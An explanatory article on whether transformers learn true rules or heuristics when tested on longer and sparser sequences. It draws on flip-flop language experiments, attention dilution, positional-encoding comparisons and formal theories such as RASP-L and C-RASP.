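# Transformers on longer and sparser sequences: telling learned structure from heuristics

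## What is the difference between a learned structure and a heuristic?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a sentence or a string of digits, and predicts what comes next. Large language models are transformers trained on very large bodies of text. Developers train every transformer on sequences of limited length, but people also use it on longer sequences and on sparser ones, where the few words that matter are scattered among many that do not. When the model still answers correctly, it may have acquired a learned structure (also called the rule), which is a procedure that follows the task's rule on every valid input. Or it may have acquired a heuristic, which is a procedure that agrees with the rule on most training inputs but departs from it on others.

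### How a transformer processes a sequence

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or a piece of one, and in the examples below it is a single digit. The transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and based its design on attention.

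For every token the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer multiplies that token's query q with the key k of each token in the sequence (a dot product) and divides by the square root of d, the length of the key vector. The result is a score s for each token. A function named softmax then converts the scores into weights:

weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)), where sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

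The weights are positive and add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. If one token's score is far above the others, that token gets nearly all the weight, and the output is nearly a copy of its value vector. If all scores are equal, the output is a plain average. In models that generate text from left to right, the layer sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

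Apart from that mask, nothing in the formula depends on the order of the tokens. A positional encoding supplies this order by marking each token's position in the sequence. In the original transformer, Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values fixed by its position. Learned encodings worked about equally well, but they chose the fixed pattern because it might let the model extrapolate to sequences longer than those in training.

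Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors on examples. Those examples come from the training distribution, which sets how probable each possible sequence is. The seed is the random number that determines a training run's initial weights or the order of its data, so two runs that differ only in the seed end with different models. Developers usually give a model an in-distribution test, which uses held-out data, meaning new sequences from the same source. An out-of-distribution test uses sequences from a different source.

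### Longer sequences and sparser ones

The two changes of source that matter here are greater length and a change in density. A model shows length generalisation if it still answers correctly on sequences longer than any it was trained on. Most tokens in a dense sequence affect the answer, while few do in a sparse one.

Length and sparsity can vary separately. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) held length at 512 tokens and varied only sparsity in its flip-flop language, a test language of write, read and ignore instructions acting on one bit of memory. In ordinary text, longer sequences tend to be sparser. A question about a contract may depend on two clauses whether the contract has three pages or three hundred. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives evidence for this tendency. When a language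 model could see only a small number of the tokens far back in a long text, it predicted the next token with nearly as little error as a model trained with all of them in view.

When longer inputs are also sparser, a drop in accuracy can come from the length itself, which adds positions the model wasn't trained on, or from the lower density.

### One task, two procedures

In one example task, a model reads a string of digits, some marked with a hash sign, and must report the last marked digit. The first digit is always marked.

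The rule is the task as just stated. A heuristic for it is to report the last marked number among the final ten tokens, or guess a random digit if there is none. Three strings show where the two procedures agree and where they differ.

| String | Tokens | Rule | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#4 1 #7 2 9 3 #5 8 6 0 1 2` | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| `#7 4 1 2 9 3 5 8 6 0 1 2` | 12 | 7 | a random digit |
| `#3 8 1 #4 6 #2 9 #5 0 #7 2 #6 4 #1 8 #3 5 #9 1 6` | 20 | 9 | 9 |

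Although the sparse string is no longer than the first, it distinguishes the learned structure from the heuristic because its final marked number lies outside the last ten tokens. The longest string does not distinguish them. The heuristic is a simple case of what Liu and colleagues call an implicit n-gram model, whose predictions depend only on the n most recent tokens.

On strings of more than ten tokens, the heuristic's average error rate depends on the density of marks, not on the length of the string. Suppose each digit after the first is marked with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the last ten tokens contain no mark is then (1 − p)¹⁰. A random digit is wrong nine times in ten, so the heuristic's error rate is 0.9 × (1 − p)¹⁰. The heuristic is wrong on about 0.09% of strings when half the digits are marked, and on about 81% when one in a hundred is. A tester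 who lengthens strings from 20 tokens to 1,000 but keeps ten marks in each reduces the density from about one half to one in a hundred, and may attribute the resulting errors to length instead of density.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot choose between them

Suppose the training strings have half their digits marked, and a model has learned the heuristic. On a held-out test of 1,000 strings, it will make fewer than one mistake on average and will score perfectly about four times in ten. On a test of 100,000 strings, it would make around 88 mistakes, but a model that follows the rule with occasional errors could make as many. If no training string has more than ten tokens, the two procedures give the same answer on every string the source can produce, so no amount of held-out data can distinguish them. Training can't distinguish them either, because it adjusts the model only in response to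 errors on such strings.

The usual name for this situation, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on the training distribution. If the procedure selects models only by that error, which of them it returns is arbitrary. A model with the right structure may be among them, but nothing guarantees that training will return it.

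They separate this from a more familiar kind of failure, in which using the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model for those images had to use it, and one would expect every training run to show the same defect. In the toy task, by contrast, the rule is at least as accurate as the heuristic on the training strings, but the data do not require a model to learn it.

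The two kinds of failure produce different patterns across training runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, confirmed that their held-out scores matched, and then gave them stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. The models' stress-test scores varied in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. If the data had rewarded a wrong feature, all the models should have done worse by a similar amount. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in transformers trained on flip-flop strings, which were apparently perfect on held-out data but had error rates on other data that varied widely from seed to seed.

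*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that deliberately produces alternative solutions by training several models on the same data while forcing each to rely on different features. This shows how many solutions the data allow. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two runs of the same model can differ by a statistically significant amount, a difference between single runs of two models may mean little. Stress-testing a transformer architecture therefore requires training it with many seeds, because results from one trained model may not hold for the others.

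### Four cases

So far a wrong answer has meant a heuristic, but a model can also go wrong in two other ways.

The first is an execution error, a wrong answer from a model that has the right procedure but carries it out imprecisely. For example, a model with softmax attention might follow the right procedure for the toy task by giving the last marked number a score of 8 and every other token a score of 0. In a string of 20 tokens, the correct token receives 99% of the weight. In a string of 10,000, it receives 23%, and the remaining 77% is spread over the other tokens. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this dilution for attention whose internal numbers have a fixed size.

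The second is that the architecture cannot express the rule. For some tasks, no setting of a given transformer's weights gives correct answers at every length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that transformers tend to generalise to longer sequences when a short program, written in a language suited to their operations, solves the task at all lengths. A model that cannot express the rule can still learn a procedure that works up to some length, which is a heuristic by the definition above. This leaves four cases.

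| | Right answers on the new test | Wrong answers on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the rule | The rule works as intended | Execution errors |
| The model has a heuristic | The test has few or no inputs on which heuristic and rule differ | The heuristic departs from the rule, perhaps because the architecture cannot express the rule |

The tester sees the result (the column) and wants to know whether the model learned the structure or a heuristic (the row). How much a result reveals depends on how probable it would have been in each case. Success on the 20-token string above reveals almost nothing, since the heuristic succeeds there as well. Success on twenty different strings like the sparse one is much stronger evidence, because random guessing would get all twenty right only about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Even this excludes only heuristics with a window of ten tokens or so,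 since a model with a window of fifty would also pass. Success rules out only particular heuristics, which the tester has to think of beforehand.

When a model fails, the pattern of its errors is more informative than their number. A model with the ten-token heuristic does well when the last mark is within ten tokens of the end and guesses when it is farther away, regardless of total length. The accuracy of the diluted model in the example depends instead on the total number of tokens, so it can fail on a very long string whose last mark is three tokens from the end, which the heuristic gets right. A model that cannot express the rule should fail with every seed and any amount of training, but a model that can express the rule and is very hard to train might fail in the same way. Real models may not fit any of these patterns exactly.

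### A difference of kind or of degree

Researchers disagree about whether the line between rule and heuristic is sharp. One position treats the two as different kinds of mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed how four language models, including Llama3-8B, completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and raise the score of matching answers. One neuron, for instance, becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Together, many such neurons give 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for correct answers, and 91% of the most important ones matched a recognisable pattern. The researchers concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised sums.

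This classifies a procedure by how it is built, whereas the definition used for the toy task classifies it by where it gives right answers, and the two can conflict. A bag of heuristics that gave the right answer for every pair of numbers up to 1,000 would be a heuristic by construction, but no test within that range could distinguish it from subtraction. It is also risky to conclude that a procedure is not an algorithm because it consists of many local parts. In a hardware circuit for addition, each gate performs a trivial operation on a few bits, all of them work at once, and no single gate adds. The circuit is an adder because a short description generates the right gates for numbers of any size.

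In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) formally defines an algorithm as a finite graph of steps, each labelled with an operation on data. A program implements the algorithm if its own steps correspond to those in the graph. His example is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which textbooks give in two versions, one using repeated subtraction and one using the remainder after division. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse is not true, because there are other ways to compute a remainder. Whether a program implements a given description therefore has a yes or no answer, but a program can implement a coarse description of a method without implementing a finer one.

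The toy task also suggests the opposing view, that the difference is one of degree. If the window holds k tokens instead of ten, and one digit in a hundred is marked, the error rate on strings longer than the window is 81% for k = 10, 33% for k = 100 and about 0.004% for k = 1,000. As k grows, the heuristic becomes the rule for all practical purposes, and no step looks like a change of kind. Psychologists had a similar argument about human thought. Pothos (2005), in *The rules versus similarity distinction*, proposed that applying a rule means judging similarity on only one or a few of an object's properties, so that rules and overall similarity are the ends of one continuum. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, replied that the two are not opposites, and that one domain of thought can use either or both at once.

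Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise reject a single yes-or-no verdict for language models. They arrange mechanisms in a hierarchy, from memorised fragments and shallow correlations up to compact circuits that capture a principle, and argue that one model contains several levels side by side. They therefore find it useful to ask which mechanisms a model relies on for a given task. Their account also allows for sharp changes, such as grokking, in which a model that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly, typically while its internal complexity falls. That looks more like one procedure replacing another than like a window growing one token at a time.

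The series of windows does not fully refute the matter-of-kind view either, because for any finite k the heuristic can only guess on some strings, while the rule has no such limit. But no physical machine meets that standard. A pocket calculator also runs out of digits, and people still describe it as adding. A claim that a model has learned the rule must therefore specify a range of inputs and a tolerated error rate. For example, both camps can agree on whether a model finds the last marked number across gaps of up to 1,000 tokens with at most one mistake in 10,000 strings.

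## What happens when the tokens that matter become sparse?

The ten-token heuristic in the toy task fails when marked digits become rare, however long the string is. Liu and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether trained transformers fail this way, training 10,625 of them on strings from the flip-flop language.

### The flip-flop language

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Strings in the flip-flop language record what happens to such a bit. They alternate between instructions (`w` for write, `r` for read or `i` for ignore) and bits (0 or 1). A write stores the bit after it. The bit after an ignore has no effect. The bit after a read must equal the bit after the most recent write. Every string begins with a write and ends with a read.

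The string `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0` is valid. The write stores 0, the two ignores don't change it, and the read returns 0. The string `w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0` is invalid because the second write replaces 0 with 1, so the read should return 1.

FFL(T, p) is a probability distribution over valid strings of T tokens, where p = (p_w, p_r, p_i) gives the probabilities of the write, read and ignore instructions. The first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read. The others are independent draws from p. The bit after each write or ignore is random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the rule determines the bit after each read.

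After each read, a model has to predict the next bit from everything that comes before it. Liu and colleagues trained and scored their models only on these predictions, because the other tokens are random. They got similar results when they had models predict every token, as in ordinary language modelling.

They also prove that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can represent the rule. The first layer marks each bit that follows a write. In the second layer, attention scores are higher for marked tokens and rise slightly with position, so the latest marked bit gets nearly all the weight. A small transformer can therefore do the task at this length, but whether training produces such a solution is an open question. This matters beyond this task because flip-flops are building blocks of more complex state tracking.

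### Sparse and dense strings

Each string has 512 tokens, of which 256 are instructions. In the training strings, 80% of the freely drawn instructions are ignores, and the rest are split equally between writes and reads. The share of ignores is 98% in the sparse test and 10% in the dense test.

| Strings | Ignores | Writes | Reads | Average number of writes | Chance that the 50 instructions before a read are all ignores |
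|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 26 | 0.000014 |
| Sparse test | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| Dense test | 10% | 45% | 45% | 115 | practically 0 |

Every valid string could appear in training, so the tests change only how common each kind of string is. The chance in the last column is 0.8⁵⁰ for training strings and 0.98⁵⁰ for sparse ones. The 160,000 strings in a standard training run would contain only about 50 reads that follow 50 ignores in a row, while the 100,000 strings in the sparse test would contain about 110,000 such reads.

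How unfamiliar these strings are depends on the procedure a model has learned. A model can copy the stored bit from the latest write. It can also copy from whichever came last, a write or a read, because an earlier read also reveals the bit. Both procedures are right on every valid string. But in training, a gap of 50 instructions with no write has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200, while a gap of 50 with neither a write nor a read occurs before about one read in 70,000. A model that copies only from writes is therefore trained on far more long gaps.

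The dense test is difficult for another reason. Each read still depends on one stored bit, and a write or an earlier read that reveals it is almost always close by. But the string contains about 115 writes instead of 26, so the model could copy many more outdated bits by mistake.

Liu and colleagues counted any score below 100% as a failure, because the correct bit is never ambiguous and errors add up when a larger computation uses many flip-flops. If one retrieval in 10,000 fails, a computation with 10,000 retrievals goes wrong about 63% of the time. To detect such rare errors, they scored each model on 353,875 reads in the sparse test and 345,781 in the dense one. If the reads were independent, a perfect score on the sparse test would put the true error rate below about one in 118,000, with 95% confidence.

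### What the trained models got wrong

On held-out strings from the training distribution, the transformers finished with no errors in 26,508 reads, except for a few runs that had not converged. On the other two tests, most of them made mistakes, on both sparse and dense strings. Liu and colleagues call these mistakes attention glitches, a term they use for any failure of an attention-based network to retrieve one particular item perfectly.

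Error rates varied widely between seeds across 500 copies of the researchers' standard model, a transformer with six layers and 19 million weights. In a smaller experiment, they combined five sets of initial weights with five orderings of the data and found that both affected the result. Error rates also rose and fell between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments in one training run, even while the error on ordinary strings stayed flat. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its held-out score therefore cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

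The LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network, did much better. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it processes tokens one at a time and carries a fixed-size state from each token to the next. Liu and colleagues trained a small LSTM, with 133,000 weights, for 500 steps, compared with 10,000 for the transformers. It made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs.

A recurrent network can store the bit in its state and leave it unchanged at every ignore. It performs the same operation at the thousandth ignore as at the first, so it does not have to search back through the string. The researchers acknowledge that recurrent networks may still fail over extremely long gaps. But their result shows that the training strings contain enough information for a network to learn the task, so the data alone cannot explain the transformers' errors.

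### Which remedies worked

Training on rare strings helped most. Liu and colleagues trained the standard model on an equal mixture of sparse, dense and intermediate strings. (The paper gives the share of ignores in the intermediate strings as 90% in one place and 80% in another.) Errors fell sharply on all three kinds, and in 6 of 25 runs the researchers found none. This is a practical fix, but it makes the sparse and dense tests in-distribution, so it does not show that the same models would work on even rarer strings, such as ones with a single write and hundreds of ignores.

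Training on ordinary strings for three or ten times as many steps helped much less, reducing errors on sparse strings but increasing them on dense ones. Model size made no consistent difference across 64 combinations of depth, vector length and number of attention heads. The largest model had about 100 million weights.

The researchers also tried changing how the model trains without changing its data. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside the model to zero during training, so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. Applying it to half the entries of the token vectors reduced errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100. Attention sharpening, which adds a penalty to the training objective when an attention head spreads its weight over many tokens, reduced errors by a factor of about ten. For dense strings, using a fixed positional encoding instead of a learned one helped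 most.

None of these techniques reliably removed the errors, and few settings improved results on both sparse and dense strings. Sharpening also introduced a new kind of mistake, because some heads put nearly all their attention weight on the wrong token, such as the first write in the string instead of the latest.

### Do the models only use recent tokens?

A simple explanation would be that these transformers are implicit n-gram models, like the ten-token heuristic. Such a model would copy the stored bit if a write or read lies within its window of recent instructions, and guess otherwise. A window of 50 instructions would produce about 0.2 errors on the 26,508 held-out reads, which is too few to notice. In the sparse test, it would answer about half of the reads that follow 50 or more ignores incorrectly, or about 16% of all reads. This matches one trend in the experiments, where accuracy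 fell as the gap grew.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why this cannot be the whole explanation. First, most answers on sparse strings were right, and accuracy stayed above guessing even across very long gaps. This rules out short windows but not very long ones, since a model with a window of 200 instructions would make errors on less than 1% of sparse reads. Second, the trained transformers also made mistakes on dense strings, which is stronger evidence. At least one of the three instructions before a dense read is a write or another read 99.9% of the time, so a model with any reasonable window would have the answer in view and should make almost no mistakes.

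The window explanation fits some smaller models better. *PaTH Attention* (2025) reports flip-flop error rates for transformers with one layer and two attention heads. One of them used rotary position encoding (RoPE), the standard choice in recent language models, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. It was wrong 6.9% of the time on ordinary strings, 40.3% on sparse ones and 0.01% on dense ones. A window of nine instructions would give error rates of about 6.7%, 42% and almost zero. The model's scores are therefore consistent with its using a window, though they don't prove that it does.

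Unlike the models in the 2023 study, this one already failed on ordinary strings, so a held-out test would have detected the problem. Together, the two results suggest that transformers fail on sparse strings in at least two ways. Some models have a short reach, which shows up on ordinary data, while others seem perfect on ordinary data but make scattered errors at both extremes.

### Choosing the latest of several writes

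A model that can reach far back still has to choose the right write. Dilution of attention, which spreads the weight over too many tokens, can interfere with this, and so can the presence of many competing writes. But Liu and colleagues show that sharp attention is not enough either. They analyse a transformer with one layer and one head that has only to track the stored bit. Its positional encoding is a single number, which grows in proportion to position. The score that the token at position i gives to the token at position j then has the form

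score(i, j) = content term + a·j + b·i + c·i·j

where a depends on the token at i, b depends on the token at j, and c is the same for all tokens.

Suppose a string of length T begins with a write and contains only ignores after it. The final token must give its highest score to position 1. The score of position 1 grows in proportion to T, but the score of the last ignore contains the term c·T². If c is positive, the last ignore will score higher than position 1 once T is large enough, however large the other terms are, so c cannot be positive.

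Suppose the second-to-last token is another write. The final token must give this write a higher score than the first one. If c is negative, the newer write's score eventually falls below the older one's, and the model returns the outdated bit. So c cannot be negative either, and must be exactly zero for the model to work at every length. Training adjusts weights in small steps and is unlikely to produce an exact zero. The model will therefore work up to some length and then select the wrong token with great confidence. The proof covers only this simplified transformer, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to show that larger trained transformers must have the same problem.

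In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) use formal logic to study an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token. If all writes score equally, a head that breaks ties by taking the rightmost token finds the latest write at once, while one that takes the leftmost finds the first. They prove that transformers restricted to leftmost tie-breaking are strictly weaker than those that use rightmost tie-breaking. Combining this with earlier work by Li and Cotterell, they conclude that the leftmost transformers can compute exactly what ordinary softmax transformers can, provided that numbers have fixed precision and there is no positional encoding. They suggest that flip-flops are hard for transformers because softmax attention cannot locate the latest write.

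That cannot directly explain errors in models with positional encodings, which most models in the 2023 study had. But it implies that models without them should have the most trouble when a string has many writes. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) report data in *TRA* that can test this. They trained nine variants of a four-layer transformer on flip-flop strings, with four seeds each, and measured the share of strings on which every answer was right. All nine scored 100% on ordinary strings. Seven of them had the following averages on the other two tests.

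| How the model represents position | Sparse strings | Dense strings |
|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| Learned vector for each position | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| Learned adjustment for each distance | 70.5% | 41.2% |
| Rotary encoding (RoPE) | 72.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 93.4% | 100% |
| Contextual position encoding (CoPE) | 95.1% | 100% |
| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% |

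Without a positional encoding, the model handled strings with three or four writes almost perfectly and failed on nearly every string with more than a hundred, as the tie-breaking account predicts. RoPE produced the opposite pattern. Errors on sparse and dense strings therefore seem to have different causes, which would explain why Liu and colleagues found it so hard to reduce both at once. The scores also agree with their finding that fixed encodings help on dense strings, since RoPE is fixed and the two learned encodings did badly on those strings.

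However, scoring whole strings exaggerates the difference between the two tests. A dense string contains about 115 reads and a sparse one about 3.5, so a model that got 1% of reads wrong at random would complete 96% of sparse strings without an error but only 31% of dense ones. Scores also vary widely between seeds. The learned adjustment by distance averages 41.2% on dense strings with a standard deviation of 47 points, so some seeds must have solved nearly every string and others almost none.

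### Attention that skips irrelevant tokens

Two of the designs from 2025 come close to removing the errors without training on rare strings. Threshold relative attention, the last row of the table, discards every token whose score is zero or less, then measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens and favours the nearest. If it discards all the ignores, the latest write is one step away whether ten or two hundred ignores lie in between. Opper and colleagues believe theirs is the first transformer to solve the original benchmark fully. However, they tested four seeds, while the 2023 study used at least 25 for each setting and found that a few lucky runs can be misleading.

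*PaTH Attention* makes the comparison between two tokens depend on what lies between them. Each intervening token t contributes a matrix I − βww^T, where I is the identity matrix and the model computes the number β and vector w from the input around t. The model multiplies these matrices together before it matches the query with the key. If β is 1, the matrix removes the part of a vector that points along w, so a write can in principle hide all the writes before it. The paper proves that a two-layer solution exists, but a trained one-layer PaTH model made no errors on ordinary or dense strings and was wrong on only 0.0001% of sparse ones.

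A model with a perfect flip-flop score can still make errors on a closely related task. Opper and colleagues also devised Flip-Flops++, in which a model reads an instruction and a string of random symbols, and must return the symbol just before or just after the first or last occurrence of a trigger symbol. They trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 500. The Forgetting Transformer, which gives older tokens less weight, scored between 52% and 76%, depending on the instruction, down from 93.4% on sparse flip-flops. The model with RoPE was right about 99% of the time when it had to find the first trigger, but at most 38% of the time when it had to find the last. TRA scored nearly 100% on three of the instructions and 95.6% on the fourth.

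### Flip-flops in English

Liu and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on a version of the task written in sentences. "Alice turns the light on" and "Alice turns the light off" were the writes, and sentences about Bob eating a banana or an apple were the ignores. After one short example, each model had to complete the sentence "The light is turned". Each was tested on 500 sequences at each length. Larger models did better, but every model's accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer.

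In a separate demonstration in May 2023, they explained the rules of the symbolic version to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. It gave correct answers for sequences of up to about 400 tokens. When they gave it a 1,000-token sequence, it interpreted `w` and `i` as "white" and "ink" and produced an explanation about drawing on paper.

These results describe language models from 2019 to 2023. They provide little evidence about sparsity, because the researchers varied length but did not report results separately by density. The tests also cannot show whether a model that answers wrongly failed to retrieve the right sentence or misunderstood a task it knew only from a prompt. The ChatGPT reply looks like a misunderstanding. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention glitches sometimes cause language models to contradict the text they are given, but say they have not tested this.

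### Adding an undo instruction

In the original language, each write replaces the previous bit, so a model never has to recover an older one. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) adds an instruction that cancels the latest write that hasn't already been undone and restores the value before it. A model now has to keep a stack, which is a list where each write adds a bit to the end and each undo removes the last one. After write 1, write 0, ignore, write 1, undo, ignore, the stack holds 1 and then 0, so a read should return 0.

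Zhou tested Mamba-2, a state-space model. State-space models are recurrent, like the LSTM, but update their state by a simpler, linear rule that makes them faster to train. The training strings had up to 50 tokens, with 80% ignores, 10% reads, and 5% each of writes and undos. On the standard flip-flop task, a two-layer model answered every read correctly in all test strings of training length and in 99.05% of strings of 51 to 100 tokens. With undo, the same design reached 98.55% and 87.35%. A one-layer model did worse, at 95.95% and 79.10%. Under Liu and colleagues' criterion, the models fail even the standard task, since neither was perfect on longer strings.

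To separate the effect of undo from the effect of length, Zhou built a test from strings within the training length. Each string has 11 writes in a row, then 10 undos in a row, then ignores and a final read, so the correct answer is the first bit written. Such strings are almost absent from training, where undos are rare and usually isolated. The two-layer model was right on only 41.10% of them, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

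Zhou concludes that the model had learned a toggle heuristic, which inverts the current bit at every undo instead of retrieving the previous one. This gives the right answer in the example above, where the last two bits on the stack were 0 and 1, but the wrong answer after two writes of 1. For further evidence, Zhou altered parts of the history in 552 strings that the model had answered correctly. In 38% of them, the model's answer depended on a bit that an undo had already discarded. The model appeared to have lost the older bits in only 2%, so Zhou attributes the problem to retrieval rather than storage.

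The evidence for toggling is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The test on the 552 strings leaves most of the correct answers unexplained. The 41% score is also lower than toggling alone would produce. Ten inversions cancel out and return the last bit written, which matches the first bit half the time if the written bits are random, so a model that only toggled would score about 50%. Something more systematic must have pushed the score lower, and the experiment does not identify it.

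It is also unclear whether Mamba-2 can represent the stack at all. Zhou relies on a proof for state-space models in general, but Mamba-2 is a simplified design and nobody has shown that the proof extends to it. If it does not, the failure is not evidence about what models tend to learn in training. Zhou also did not test a transformer and trained each model with only one seed, although the 2023 results varied a lot between seeds.

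## On which tasks can a transformer generalise to greater length at all?

When a transformer fails on longer strings, as with Mamba-2 on the undo task, the model may be unable to represent the rule at all. A tester has to settle whether it can before treating the failure as evidence that training favours heuristics.

A transformer can generalise to greater length on a task only if the same weights work at both the shorter and the longer lengths, and training can find those weights from the shorter strings. Weights that are right for every string of 20 tokens may be useless at 40.

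### Rules as short programs

Zhou and colleagues turned this into a question about programming. They use RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a 2021 language whose operations match those of a transformer. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one layer. The program takes in a sequence and returns one of the same length, whose last item is the predicted next token. RASP-L does not allow loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as often as a long input would require.

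RASP-L also limits what a program may do with positions. A program can compare two positions or move one step from a position, but it cannot halve a position or add two together. Positional encodings that a model learns for such arithmetic on 20 tokens would probably not support it on 50 tokens.

The operation that imitates attention is `kqv`. For each token, it selects those tokens so far that stand in a given relation to it, and returns the average, minimum or maximum of their values. One such line is enough to sort a list of different numbers:

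```
def next_tok_sort(x):
    return kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')
```

Here `gt` means "greater than", so the program returns the smallest number so far that is greater than the current one. Suppose the prompt is 4, 12, 3, 7, followed by 0 as a separator.

| Current token | Greater numbers so far | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 12, 3, 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 12, 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 12, 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 |
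| 12 | none | 0 (the default value, which can mark the end) |

Nothing in the line depends on the length of the list. Transformers sorted lists of 50 items well when the longest lists in their training data had at least 35 items.

The RASP-Generalization Conjecture applies to transformers trained until they are nearly perfect on the training distribution. Such a model is likely to generalise to greater length under three conditions:

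- **Realisability.** One transformer can solve the task at all lengths.
- **Simplicity.** The solution can take the form of a short RASP-L program.
- **Diversity.** The training data rule out every shorter program that agrees with the rule on training strings and departs from it on others.

The diversity condition directly concerns heuristics. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. If so, it would tend to find a heuristic instead of the rule if the heuristic also fits and is shorter.

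Their main example is counting. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end token. A short program can do this: it reads the two endpoints, repeatedly adds one to the latest number, and stops at the second endpoint. Every number is a single token and the endpoints are random, so training covers the steps and only the length of the run is new at test time. Models trained on runs of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100. When training included lengths of 60 or more, they were almost perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. When all training runs had the same length, the models did not generalise at all, as the diversity condition suggests.

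The researchers also gave these models random sequences that counting would never produce. The models almost always added one to the latest number, even on sequences longer than those in training. Some wrote the end token too early, which probably explains their failures on longer sequences.

In the parity task, a model must report whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. On this task and on addition, models did no better than chance on examples only five tokens longer than those in training. They could copy longer strings if no symbol occurred twice, but not if the strings used only two distinct symbols.

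The conjecture's predictions of failure are less certain than its predictions of success. A short program proves that a task is simple, but such a program may exist even if nobody has found it.

### Rules as comparisons of counts

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with a language precise enough for proofs. A program in this language, C-RASP (counting RASP), counts the tokens so far that have some property, adds or subtracts such counts, and compares them. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, it checks whether #a > #b. To decide whether brackets balance, it checks that the closing brackets so far never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. The version used for most of the results can also use periodic positional information, such as whether a position is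 odd or even, and local positional information, such as which token comes just before.

The main theorem is about an idealised learner. For each n, the learner receives the correct output for every string of up to n/2 tokens. Among the transformers that have room for n tokens and make no mistakes on these strings, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. The complexity measure includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention between distant positions.

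If a task has a C-RASP program, then for all large enough n, every transformer this learner picks after training on strings up to length n/2 is correct on all strings up to length n. The proof relies on there being only finitely many algorithms below a given complexity. Each wrong algorithm first fails at some finite length, and the learner discards it once the training strings reach that length, so only correct algorithms remain once they are long enough.

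Huang and colleagues show that some tasks lie outside the theorem by splitting a string in half. When a transformer covered by the theorem processes the second half, it can use only about log N bits of information about the N tokens in the first half. This is enough for counting, since a count up to 1,000 fits in ten bits, but copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 bits requires all 1,000.

| Task | C-RASP program? | Reason |
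|---|---|---|
| More a's than b's | Yes | It compares two counts |
| Balanced brackets of one type | Yes | It compares two counts at every position |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | Yes | The model finds the current symbol in the prompt and copies the next one |
| Whether a string of a's has even length | Only with periodic positions | Positions alternate between odd and even |
| Copying a string with repeats | No | The first half contains too much information |
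| Adding two long numbers | No | Also too much information |
| Parity | No | Counts can be compared, but not tested for evenness |
| Whether the last symbol other than e is b | No | The program cannot pick out the latest of many symbols |

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and measured length generalisation at 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, success and failure matched the theory. They also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. The models generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers found programs and failed on the four for which they proved that none exists. The theory has a strong record on these tests, but the researchers chose training settings partly by accuracy on lengths up to 100, so only longer strings are a clean test.

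The negative predictions are less certain than the positive ones. The theorem does not rule out that a transformer generalises from length n/2 to n on a task with no C-RASP program, and the impossibility proof for parity applies to C-RASP, not to every transformer.

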